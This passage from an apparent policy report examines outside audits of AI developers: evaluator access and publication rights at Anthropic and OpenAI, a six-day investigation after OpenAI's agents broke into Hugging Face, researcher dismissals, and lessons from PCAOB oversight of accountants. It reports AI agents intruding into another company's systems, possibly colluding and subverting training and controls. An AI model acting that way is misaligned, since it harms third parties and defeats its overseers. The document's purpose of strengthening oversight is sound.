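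Some AI claims are closer to a meter reading. Northgate's claim that only 12 employees could copy its model weights depends on permission settings that two auditors should read the same way. A bonus for getting such facts right could work, but paying extra only for them would give auditors a reason to neglect the judgements that matter more, such as whether 12 people was too many. It may be better to pay a flat fee for the whole audit, use repeat checks to catch false or careless statements of fact, and remove auditors who make them often.

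An assigned AI auditor also needs more help from the company it audits than the auditors in Gujarat did. They could take a sample at a factory's outlet with little help from its managers. An AI auditor needs the developer's engineers to explain the logs, set up accounts and say which version of a model customers are using. A developer that resents its assigned auditor can hinder the audit by answering questions slowly and literally, without refusing any.

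## Giving auditors access and letting them publish

Northgate's auditor would have missed the unlisted backup program if it had been able to read only the company's written policy, no matter how honest and well paid the auditor was.

### What an auditor has to see and hear

Tests of a finished model answer only some of an auditor's questions. On 28 July 2026 METR published what it thinks outsiders should establish after AI agents misbehave. According to The Decoder's summary, this includes which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether copies of a model colluded, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fix would deal with the cause. Auditors can't trace behaviour to a training run without that run's records, or judge a planned fix without seeing the plan. Mother Jones reports that METR would ideally like outside researchers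 to have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

Records also leave things out. If an engineer switched off a monitoring system for an afternoon, the log may show nothing unusual. The engineer may remember switching it off, but the auditor has to be able to ask her. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that employees tell outsiders what they are missing. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Privacy matters because few engineers will criticise a project while its manager is listening.

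The auditor also needs control of its report, because a developer that can delete whatever it likes from the report can show the auditor everything and still keep damaging findings from being published.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let three outsiders investigate. Two worked for METR, and the third, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the conditions they worked under unusually frankly.

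OpenAI originally planned one two-day visit, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. After the researchers' first report raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, the company invited them back for 5 and 6 August. Their second report noted that the data was still incomplete, so they returned on 15 and 16 August to work with fuller data. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits, which the researchers believe greatly strengthened their work. But if OpenAI had kept to the original plan, the researchers would have had to draw conclusions from data they had reason to doubt.

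Even six days was far too little time for them to read the material, which included about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. To read just the transcripts while on site, each of the three would have had to finish one every seven minutes, eight hours a day. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

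OpenAI supplied the credits for this analysis, so its own models presumably did much of the reading, which is awkward in an investigation of misbehaviour by OpenAI's models. An auditor in this position should at least read a random sample of the transcripts itself and compare its notes with the agents'.

The scope was narrow too. OpenAI set the dates the researchers could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the researchers answered seven specific questions. They did not look into earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, the quality of the company's investigation or its planned remedies. So the public could not learn from the review whether OpenAI had fixed the problem, although METR had put that question on its list the day before the first visit. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one can supply the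 basic facts sooner.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but used about $400,000 worth of free credits. That is less than 1 per cent of the $71 million in commitments it had just raised, so it could probably pay for them itself next time. It would still need the developer's permission to use the models so heavily.

OpenAI agreed that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work in general, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. METR's private version quoted the agents' written reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed only 30 of these excerpts in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR also changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. The report opens with METR's statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

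In a footnote, the researchers say they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this worry affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. If they had not disclosed this, readers could not have detected the effect, and the review would have looked more independent.

### The conditions evaluators asked for

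In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised something much deeper than a few short visits. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months, with access to its internal systems and staff. On 18 September, before either company had announced detailed terms, a group of researchers and evaluators set out five conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026):

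1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. The developer does not own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make any reward depend on their findings.
2. Several organisations with different expertise take part, and they may report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company gets a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
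4. The company does not retaliate against an evaluator for an unflattering conclusion, for example with a lawsuit, and the evaluator can be confident of keeping its funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. The only exceptions protect data belonging to customers and other third parties.

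The signatories include the well-known AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio. The staff stood to gain from good terms for evaluators, but they also knew better than most people what earlier terms had lacked.

The letter cites the AEF-1 standard, a ready-made set of terms for outside evaluations, as an example of how to put such conditions in writing. It lists work by METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early cases of adoption. METR's work was its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

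### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

The two companies wanted more control than the letter would give them. As late as 5 October, both were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, according to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* in The Indian Express. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly moved on. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was seeking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

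Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI signed with its four assessors on 16 November. The table's Anthropic column is based on reports of the company's announcement in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The OpenAI columns are based mainly on the statements by OpenAI and Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes, with details from Mother Jones and Boise State Public Radio.

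| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo | OpenAI with METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and duration | Six people; no reported end date | Six people for four months | Not reported |
| Systems open to them | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can use, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data, test results and monitoring records | METR: OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and its monitoring records. Transluce: approved models and documents. Goodfire: the inner workings of models |
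| Freedom to speak with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague | Approved staff only; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else | Transluce: approved researchers only. The other two: not reported |
| Payment | METR takes no fee but accepts free use of models | Not reported; Apollo believes evaluators should be paid | METR takes no fee. The other two: not reported |
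| Grounds for redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information |
| Right to publish | Yes, without Anthropic's approval | Two reports, after redaction, with a special rule for what staff say | Yes, after redaction; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| Right to say what was removed | METR may dispute redactions in public without revealing the contents | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Evaluators may disclose whether OpenAI made major redactions |

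Anthropic nearly meets the letter's condition on access. Its main departure is that it withholds the model's architecture, the design of the network, which can affect whether outsiders can follow the model's reasoning. Clubic reports that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. OpenAI falls much further short because it selects the material and the people for each assessment. It also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

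OpenAI does better at using several organisations, since it signed with four at once, while only METR has full access at Anthropic. However, the four will mostly study different things, so if one misses a problem, the others may never look for it. Transluce, for example, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour after training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

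METR meets most of the letter's independence condition at both companies. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models as they compute, is harder to judge. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, and he thinks their agreement looks a lot like contract work. Such work may help OpenAI fix real problems, but the public should not treat it as an audit of OpenAI. Anthropic's agreement with Faculty has a similar weakness, because Faculty's parent company, Accenture, has other significant business with Anthropic.

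Reportedly, neither company has promised evaluators a way to contact its board directly or protection from lawsuits. Donor funding protects METR's income from an angry developer, who can still retaliate in other ways, such as by ending METR's access.

METR's Frontier Risk Report is also a practical comparison for redaction, because the letter counts it as an early adoption of AEF-1. In it, METR stated that, except where noted, no participating company had removed anything important to its conclusions. METR's terms with Anthropic and Apollo's with OpenAI allow a statement at least as informative. OpenAI's general practice is weaker because evaluators can disclose only whether major redactions occurred, so they may not be able to tell readers whether those redactions mattered to the conclusions.

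METR's terms are not what Anthropic offers everyone. According to NDTV, the company is setting up three tiers:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact, and the evaluators can challenge the redactions publicly.
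- The top tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights. Only METR has it.

Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides establish a working relationship. The power to approve a whole report goes far beyond what is necessary to protect secrets, though Anthropic may well want to see whether a new evaluator can handle them before giving it wide access. It also fails to meet the letter's condition of full editorial control. If SecureBio's review is favourable, readers will not know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights after the review.

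Auditors with good terms also need enough people to use them. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that the comparison works against the company, because big banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established process. He expects Anthropic's six evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents that employee-level access gives them. Krell still prefers the arrangement to having none, and wants more evaluators as the models become more capable.

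### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Von Arx points out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem really free to speak to employees. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI dictated different terms to each assessor. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

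OpenAI defends the access it gives assessors. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that they would see some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen because they matter most for checking key safety claims. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that the company expected to deepen these relationships over time. According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI also says assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

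The critics are right about the promise, because employees can read the messages their teams exchange and don't have to consult the company before a serious conversation with a colleague. The lack of standards is also a weak excuse, since the evaluators' letter had been public for two months and Anthropic had granted broader access a month earlier. OpenAI had also said in September that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing. That position fits the November agreements much better than Altman's pledge does.

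Narrow access can still produce a good audit of a narrow claim. Apollo is testing four specific claims about whether models subvert their training and controls, and complete training records could be more useful for some of that work than a year of office messages. But Apollo loses the chance to stumble on a problem that nobody had thought to make a claim about, which an engineer's complaint in Slack might have revealed.

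### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside reviewers.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. Nobody gave him details or put anything in writing, and talking to METR was his job, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni gives a similar account in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took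 as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies sharing any. In a published letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three say Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said it forgives employees' good-faith mistakes. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, in which OpenAI also says it generally keeps employment matters private. An earlier statement, which appears in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI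 Fires Three Safety Researchers*, was no more specific about what the three had done.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because a company would withhold the details whether it was protecting its former employees' privacy or had invented a pretext. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI has not pulled back entirely, since METR was among the four assessors in November. The researchers also feared that colleagues would become afraid to speak, which is much harder to check because there is no record of what people chose not to say.

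Either account, if true, is a problem for auditors. If Korbak is right, employees can lose their jobs for helping an auditor. If OpenAI is right, three experienced researchers broke the rules on what they could share, even though at least one of them dealt with outside reviewers as part of his job. Less experienced colleagues may then decide it is safer to share nothing.

OpenAI's list of approved staff has one advantage, because an engineer on the list knows she may talk to Apollo. But OpenAI also knows who is on the list, so it can guess who said something damaging. A better rule would let any employee answer an auditor's questions on any subject except a few the company had named in writing, such as customers' data. It would also protect employees who made an honest mistake about which subjects were excluded.

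### Keeping secrets without hiding findings

Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. A description of a weakness in a company's monitoring could help people exploit it. Customers did not agree to let outsiders publish their conversations, and rivals could use details of how a developer trained its best model and how much computing power it used. An evaluator who works with two developers may also carry ideas from one to the other without meaning to.

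Reuters reported two measures under discussion to prevent such leaks. One would have the developer's employees watch embedded evaluators work, which would make a private interview impossible. The other would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If that applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and no other evaluator has METR's level of access at Anthropic. Anthropic uses a third method. Clubic reports that METR's embedded team keeps its work from everyone else at METR, even colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents the six embedded evaluators from asking those colleagues for help, which is a tolerable drawback.

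The harder cases are those in which a secret and a finding appear in the same sentence. Suppose that Northgate's auditor writes:

> For 11 days in May, Northgate trained its largest model on 40,000 chips with the monitoring system switched off, because very long conversations made the system crash.

Northgate can fairly object to publishing the number of chips, which would interest competitors. It can also ask to delay the reason for the shutdown, because until it repairs the system anyone could use a long conversation to crash it. The published version could then read:

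> For 11 days in May, Northgate trained its largest model with the monitoring system switched off. We have removed one detail for commercial reasons and another for security until 1 September. Neither changes our conclusion.

The redacted report still states the bad finding and shows readers what kind of information was removed. If Northgate could also delete "for 11 days", readers would not know whether the monitoring had failed for an hour or a month. Redactions should therefore remove supporting details before conclusions, and each should have a stated reason and, where possible, an end date.

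Someone outside the company also has to see what it removed. Anthropic gave METR its unredacted sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) judged the redactions against four criteria, including their scope. METR also tried to mark where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions. Readers then had to trust METR's judgment of the redactions instead of Anthropic's description of them.

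The contract needs to define "confidential". Reuters saw a contract between a developer and an evaluator that can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If everything an evaluator learns on site counts as confidential, such a clause lets the developer veto the report. Anthropic's narrow categories, fixed before the work starts, avoid this. Apollo's terms offer partial protection. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it may ask Apollo to remove evidence behind a conclusion.

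Apollo's terms also contain an unusual rule that it cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This is partly good practice, because engineers can be mistaken and a careful auditor looks for a second source anyway. But OpenAI controls many of the records that Apollo would use as the second source. If an engineer told Apollo that monitoring had been off for a weekend, and OpenAI neither confirmed it nor provided the logs, Apollo could not report what the engineer had said. It could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions, and readers should take such a statement seriously.

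### Access that a developer can withdraw

Anthropic and OpenAI give evaluators access by contract, and no law requires them to continue. Experts told Reuters that without agreed standards and legislation, evaluators were at the mercy of the companies they examined. Anthropic cannot veto a damaging report by METR, but it could decline to continue the arrangement. Apollo's contract with OpenAI lasts four months, so its staff will be writing their reports around the time OpenAI decides whether to invite them back.

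Public attention gives developers some reason not to end an evaluator's access abruptly. If METR lost its access a week after publishing a critical report, it could announce this, and many people would conclude that the developer was retaliating. But a developer can reduce access gradually, by approving fewer interviews or moving sensitive discussions to a system the evaluator cannot read. The evaluator might not notice, and if it did, it would have to decide whether a public complaint was worth the risk of losing the access it still had.

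Better contracts could reduce this risk by setting a minimum term, requiring several months' notice and obliging the developer to publish its reasons for ending the arrangement early. They could let the evaluator publish findings after it had left, on the same terms as before. They could also require a record of every request for data or an interview that the developer refused, so that a gradual reduction in access would be visible. Even then, an evaluator whose contract had ended could not return to check whether the developer had fixed the problems it found.

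## Checking the auditors' work

An auditor with full access and the right to publish can still file a false report, either to please a client or because it skipped the tests. Readers can't tell from the report, and neither can an official who licensed the auditor two years earlier. Someone has to recheck the work, but an overseer with little money can recheck only a small part of it. Whether that is enough depends on what a dishonest auditor stands to gain and lose.

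### When a false report pays

Call the auditor's gain from a false report B. It might be a renewed contract, or the money saved by not running the tests. The overseer repeats the audit with probability p, and a repeat exposes the falsehood with probability d. If both happen, the auditor suffers a loss L in fines, lost clients and perhaps its licence. Its expected loss is p × d × L, so a false report pays when

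B > p × d × L

Suppose an auditor will keep a $2 million contract if it approves a developer's weak safeguards, but would lose $5 million if exposed. The overseer repeats one audit in five, and a repeat finds the problem half the time. The auditor's expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × $5 million, or $0.5 million, which is far too little to outweigh the contract.

The overseer could remove the profit by raising p to 0.8, which means repeating four audits in five. It could instead raise L to $20 million, but a small evaluator may not have that much to lose. Improving the repeats would not be enough on its own, because the expected loss would rise only to $1 million even if they always exposed the lie. If the overseer also repeated two audits in five, the expected loss would reach $2 million.

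Because the three numbers multiply, a heavy penalty achieves nothing if nobody checks. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only where the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Higher wages act like a heavier penalty because an official who is caught has more to lose.

The formula assumes that an auditor will cheat whenever it expects to gain, and most people at METR or Apollo probably don't think this way. They may care more about avoiding disgrace than about money, which amounts to a larger L. The formula also leaves out honest mistakes. No penalty will deter an auditor that doesn't know its report is wrong, so the overseer needs repeat checks to find incompetence as well as to deter lying.

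### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

The most developed overseer of auditors is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an American non-profit that Congress created in 2002. It registers the firms that audit listed companies, writes their auditing standards, inspects their work and disciplines them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It inspects firms with 100 or more listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and the law requires it to publish a report on each inspection.

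Inspectors read the auditor's files, question its staff and decide whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion when it signed, rather than repeating the whole audit. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that the PCAOB chooses audits largely by risk and picks some at random. The PCAOB keeps its choices secret until it notifies the firm.

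The SEC (2026) approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million for the year, most of it from a fee on listed companies and brokers. Audit firms do not pay the fee, so they cannot withhold it from a strict inspector. According to Accounting Today's *PCAOB to tighten budget in 2026*, the PCAOB planned to finish the year with 817 employees.

The table gives the share of inspected audits in which the firm had too little evidence to support its opinion.

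| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

A deficiency means that the auditor signed without enough evidence, though the PCAOB (2026) cautions in its report on Deloitte that the client's accounts were not necessarily wrong. Deficiencies remain common outside the four largest firms. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) gives a deficiency rate of 39 per cent for all audits the PCAOB inspected in 2024. Inspectors also found fault with 66 per cent of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

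The PCAOB can also press a firm to fix its quality control by threatening to publish criticisms of it. The PCAOB must keep these criticisms secret for 12 months, and may publish them only if the firm has not dealt with them by then. In March 2026 the PCAOB (2026) published criticisms of one firm that had missed this deadline. The threat requires almost no resources from the PCAOB, but the firm's clients spend the year unaware of the problem.

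### Whether inspections improved audits

George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, believes that pressure from inspections has substantially improved audits since 2002. Deficiency rates are weak evidence for this because the PCAOB both selects and judges the audits. A lower rate could mean better audits, easier selections or more lenient inspectors. Restatements, in which companies correct published accounts, are a more independent measure, although a company may never discover that its accounts were wrong.

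In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), Kramer doubts the latest figures. He calculates that the earlier trend would have brought the four largest firms' combined rate down from 20 per cent in 2024 to between 14 and 17 per cent in 2025, but it fell to 8 per cent. He puts the odds of Ernst & Young's improvement happening by chance at about 1 in 6,000.

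Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the profession's own association, warns that results may not be comparable from year to year. That warning applies to good results as well as bad ones.

Kramer suspects that someone removed findings from the reports. Firms can challenge a draft before the PCAOB's board and then ask the SEC to review the final version, and both steps are secret. The reports on the four firms had the same date in 2025, but their dates were spread over nine weeks in 2026. Kramer admits that he is speculating, and no public evidence shows that anyone intervened improperly. But the overseer's leadership had changed in ways that make it reasonable to ask whether someone did.

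The PCAOB's chair was forced out in July 2025. That year the House of Representatives also passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. In January 2026 the SEC (2026) named a new chairman, who had spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, and three other new board members. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and its penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that the PCAOB was planning in August to close its office for investors.

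The SEC's chairman argues that financial discipline and effective regulation go together, and the 2026 budget cut was only 9.4 per cent. The change in inspections may matter more. *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* (Vien) describes plans to examine fewer individual audit files and concentrate on firms' systems of quality control. A good system can prevent the same mistake in hundreds of audits. But an inspector who reads only about the system will not learn that staff ignored it, which is how certifiers approved dangerous factories. *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* (Corso, 2026) reports that in June the PCAOB also proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate those systems.

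### How KPMG learned which audits to fix

In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits. KPMG tried to improve its results partly by hiring Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected it. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), whose facts KPMG admitted, describes what followed.

Sweet left the PCAOB for KPMG in April 2015, taking the PCAOB's confidential list of the KPMG audits it planned to inspect that year and its criteria for choosing them. Within days of his arrival, senior colleagues asked for the list. He testified that one of them told him to remember who was paying him. By then KPMG had locked nearly all the audit files, so it was too late to change them.

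KPMG got the next year's list early enough to use it. Sweet had helped Cynthia Holder, a friend at the PCAOB, get a job at KPMG. In March 2016 Holder's friend Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB and was angry about missing a promotion, phoned her and read out the names of 13 clients. KPMG had already issued its opinions on those clients' accounts, but auditors had 45 days to finish assembling their files. KPMG staff used the time to review the files of seven banks and suggest changes, and told colleagues that the reviews were part of a routine exercise covering 35 banks.

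Inspectors had often criticised how KPMG checked banks' allowances for bad loans. In 2016 they had no comments on the general allowance, and they called two of the audits Sweet had reviewed especially good. After the leak came to light, the PCAOB inspected ten other bank audits instead and found deficiencies in six, all concerning those allowances. The ten banks may have been harder to audit, but the contrast suggests that advance notice greatly improved KPMG's inspection results.

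In February 2017 Wada passed on a list of 47 audits, and Sweet warned one KPMG partner, which made her suspicious. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which told the PCAOB. No inspector had discovered the scheme. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its auditors on internal training exams.

Most of the criminal convictions did not stand. Courts convicted Wada and a former KPMG executive of wire fraud in 2019, but in December 2023 an appeal court returned the case so that the trial court could dismiss it, according to King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023). A judge also threw out Holder's conviction, after she had served eight months in prison. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) explains that her conviction depended on treating confidential regulatory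 information as property. A law that creates an overseer of AI auditors should therefore make it a specific offence to leak or use the list of planned checks.

An auditor that has the list of audits to be repeated can work carefully on those and do whatever it likes on the rest. Even if the overseer still repeats one audit in five, p, the chance of being repeated, is zero for the other four.

A cooling-off period would have kept Sweet and Holder from moving straight to the firm they had inspected, or at least made their information out of date. It would not have stopped Wada, who leaked while he was still at the PCAOB. A leaked list would also be less useful if auditors had to deposit a complete copy of their files on the day they signed a report and the overseer drew its sample afterwards, because it would then be too late to improve the files. KPMG later shortened its own deadline for locking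 files from 45 days to two working days.

### Why one random repeat a year is weak

Suppose that six frontier developers each undergo one audit a year, and the overseer can repeat only one of them, chosen at random. Each developer's audit then has a 5/6 chance of not being repeated in a given year, and a (5/6)³ chance, or about 58 per cent, of not being repeated for three years in a row. If a repeat exposes a false report only half the time, an auditor that lies about the same developer every year has about a 77 per cent chance of going undetected for all three years. The developer would probably have replaced its leading model several times by then.

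Gujarat's unannounced backchecks covered 20 per cent of pollution auditors' readings. Each auditor reports many readings, so at that rate an auditor who invented 20 of them would have only about a 1 per cent chance of having none rechecked. A frontier AI overseer that samples whole audits has very few chances to catch anyone.

An overseer learns little from repeating a single AI audit. If it found a serious error, it could not tell whether the auditor was usually careless or had made one bad mistake. The PCAOB, by contrast, inspected 64 audits at each of the four largest firms in 2025, enough to compare one firm with another.

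Choosing which audits to check based on their risk would help. The overseer could look first at an unusually cheap audit, a new auditor's first report, or a clean report on a developer that has had several incidents. It should still choose some audits at random, or auditors will learn what a low-risk report looks like.

### Better ways to re-check an AI audit

The overseer can repeat part of every audit with the same effort as repeating one in full. Suppose each of the six audits contains 60 findings of fact, such as who could copy the model weights on a certain date. An overseer with time to repeat 60 findings could repeat one entire audit or ten findings from each of the six.

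If an audit contains three false findings among its 60, an overseer who repeats ten random findings from every audit has about a 43 per cent chance of catching at least one, compared with 17 per cent if the overseer repeats one whole audit in six. Over three years, the chance of catching none falls from 58 per cent to about 19 per cent. These figures assume that a repeat always exposes a false finding. They also make checking part of every audit look slightly better than it is, because six visits cost more than one, and the two methods are equally likely to catch a false finding if it is the only one in the audit. However, checking part of every audit means that every auditor knows to expect a visit.

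Repeating part of an audit works when the facts being checked don't change. To repeat a test of how a model behaves, the overseer has to use the same version of the model, with the same filters and tools. The developer would therefore have to keep a frozen copy until the overseer had finished. Otherwise, it could blame any difference in results on an update.

Hiring two auditors for the same claim is better suited to questions of judgement. They should work separately and submit their reports on the same day, so that neither can copy the other. If each misses four in ten serious faults and their mistakes are unrelated, only about 16 per cent of those faults will escape both. But if they learned the same methods at the same organisation, they may miss the same faults. Two auditors also cost twice as much and use up scarce specialists, so they are best reserved for claims about the most serious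 dangers, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

An overseer can also test auditors by planting faults, since it then already knows what they should find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012), which proposes that whoever hires a monitor should secretly change something at random and see whether the monitor reports it. In Gujarat, pollution already varied enough for backchecks to test auditors without planted changes. At an AI developer, an overseer could add a harmless but unauthorised account to the permission settings, or mix a few invented examples of deception into a model's records.

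Planted faults have to be ones that a competent audit should find. If the overseer hid three unapproved entries in an access log of 2,400, an honest auditor that checked a random sample of 60 would miss all three about 93 per cent of the time. Someone at the developer also has to help plant the faults, and could warn the auditor. Even without a warning, an auditor that suspected a fault was planted might report it while staying quiet about the real ones, so planted faults measure competence better than honesty.

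Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be transparent and reproducible wherever possible. If an auditor publishes its method, university researchers can look for mistakes at no cost to the overseer and rerun tests that need only the public version of a model, though they cannot check claims about private logs. Publishing the exact test questions would let a developer train its next model to pass them, so the auditor should withhold the questions until it has stopped using them.

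The cheapest method is to review an auditor's last audit after something goes wrong. If a model breaks into another company's systems, for example, the overseer can check whether the auditor had seen the warning signs. The overseer already knows where to look, so d is high. But the harm has happened by then, and a false report may never lead to an incident. The reviewers also have to judge the auditor by what it could have known at the time, because some signs may seem obvious only after an accident. California's AB 1405 requires registered auditors to keep their supporting documents for at least ten years, which should make such reviews easier if the overseer can demand the documents.

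I expect an overseer with a small budget to get the most from deposited files, partial repeats of every audit, and a review after each serious incident.

### An overseer for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues model their "auditor of auditors" on the PCAOB. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public studies of the number and quality of audits. These studies could begin before any legislature acts.

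The strongest reason for a separate overseer is that neither the developer nor its auditor has much incentive to reveal a bad audit. An overseer that sees several auditors' work can also notice when one never finds a problem. The PCAOB shows that an overseer can get steady funding from an industry without taking money from the firms it inspects, and can publish results that make bad auditors easy to identify.

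An overseer of AI audits would not need the PCAOB's 817 employees to check six audits a year. A few specialists inside an existing regulator could do the work if they had the power to demand files and enter developers' premises. Several American states and the EU could also share one team. But everyone qualified to inspect an AI audit is also qualified to carry one out, so each inspector hired may mean one fewer auditor.

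For the same reason, people would move between the overseer and the auditors even more than they do in accounting. A lifetime ban on such moves would keep good people away from both. A one-year cooling-off period in each direction would do less harm, especially if inspectors had to report job offers at once and only two or three people knew which findings the overseer would repeat.

Giving the job to the PCAOB itself would require a new law, because its legal task is to oversee the audits of listed companies and brokers, not audits of AI safety claims. *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026) reports that the PCAOB created a "Super Intelligence Unit" in November, but this does not change its legal task.

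The PCAOB's independence from politicians has lately been the weakest part of its design. It is a non-profit, but the SEC appoints its board and approves its budget each year, so a new administration could quickly change both. An AI overseer with the same structure would be just as exposed, and governments have strong views on AI companies. Fixing its levy in law for five years and staggering board members' terms would slow such changes, though Congress could still abolish the overseer.

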